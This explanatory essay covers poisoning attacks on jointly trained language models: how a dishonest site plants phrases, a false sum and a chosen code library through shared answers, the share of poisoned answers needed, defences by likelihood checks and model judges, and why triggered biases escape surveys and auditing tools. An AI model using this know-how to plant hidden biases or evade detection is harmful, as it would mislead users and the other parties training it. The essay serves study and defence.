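Language models usually get further training after learning from text. In one common method, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Sites can share this work by exchanging written answers instead of weights. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested what a dishonest site could do.

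Each answer's score is compared with the others for the same question:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two of four answers are right and score 1, and the other two score 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training applies an answer's advantage to every word in it. If a right answer contains an irrelevant slogan in its reasoning, the model learns to repeat the slogan along with the mathematics.

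In the main experiments, three honest participants and one dishonest one jointly trained models with 1.5 billion weights. After about 40 rounds, almost all answers from the honest participants' models contained a planted phrase. The false sum 2 + 2 = 5 appeared in about 90 per cent of the relevant cases. More than half of the answers to programming tasks used a code library the attacker had chosen.

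Blagoev and colleagues estimate that an attack should still work when a fifth of the answers to a question are poisoned. If ten countries answered every question equally often, one dishonest country would supply only a tenth of the answers. But if each country chose its own questions and supplied all the answers to them, it would control the whole comparison.

They tested two defences. One checks whether the shared model would have been likely to write the answer, which mainly suits groups whose sites all have the same model. The other asks a language model to judge the answer. Together, the defences stopped every attack except one that made correct answers needlessly long. The coordinator has an advantage because it can read what the sites exchange. But a judge that recognises a wrong sum would have more trouble recognising a one-sided account of a border war, and the judge may itself have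 a national bias.

### Survey answers and open-ended behaviour

Project Tapestry openly tried to give a model a particular culture's outlook, as a service to its members. According to the AI Alliance, further training on culturally grounded text changed the model's answers to values surveys but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. Closing that gap became one of the project's three tasks for autumn 2026.

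*Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot* (jneums, 2026), a proposed addition to Tapestry's code, describes the experiment. One version of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, was trained on Arabic Wikipedia articles about subjects such as religion, law and family. A comparison version was trained on Arabic articles about subjects such as weather, sport and mathematics. Both then answered, in Arabic, a survey that places countries on two scales of values, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival to self-expression.

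In the final test, which used four different selections of articles, the culturally grounded version was 0.051 closer to Egypt's position than the comparison version. This effect was small, since an early version of the scale put Egypt and Sweden about 2.1 apart. Relative to the untrained model, the shift was 0.039, below the 0.05 minimum for success that the experimenter had set in advance. The effect disappeared with a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions.

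Earlier runs show that a single sample can mislead. In one run, the difference was 0.080 and looked highly significant, but in a run with freshly collected articles it was −0.008. In several runs, telling the model to answer as an Egyptian moved its survey answers more than the training did.

The experiment tested behaviour by having the model write what it would do in a given situation, then using a program to match the text to the closest of several set actions. One run found no shift in behaviour, but a later run on the basic model found a shift of 0.067 toward Egypt, so the evidence is more mixed than the AI Alliance's summary suggests. The training sets were also tiny, with at most about 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 6 billion for the smallest model in the 250-document experiments.

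An attacker therefore cannot treat changed survey answers as proof of a lasting bias. The bias must appear when people ask ordinary questions and persist while the other countries keep training. The Tapestry result does not rule out such a bias, since Waight and colleagues showed that enough one-sided text can change open-ended answers. But it suggests that a small contribution of national text might change little that users would notice.

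A tester who relies on surveys could see changed answers and accuse a country whose data had hardly affected the model's behaviour. The tester could also miss a bias that appears only in longer conversations, in another language or after a trigger, because the survey answers stayed the same. Surveys are still worth running. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models often give neutral answers to direct survey questions, but it found that for most of the values it examined, those answers predicted which of two actions a model chose in a concrete situation. However, a choice between two options is easier to test than free writing.

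Questioning a model directly can also help detect poisoning. Draganov and colleagues put questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" to models with a planted preference for Reagan. A second model judged the answers and flagged something odd in every test of the poisoned models, but also in 30 per cent of tests of a clean one. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Both methods were unreliable when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

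The members can measure a country's influence without agreeing on who owns the island. If the coordinator can see individual updates, it can build the shared model with and without the tenth country's update, ask both versions the same open questions in all ten languages, and count how often adding the update moves the answer toward that country's official position. Repeating this over many rounds would help separate a steady push from chance. Whether the push is a legitimate perspective would still depend on what the members had agreed to contribute.
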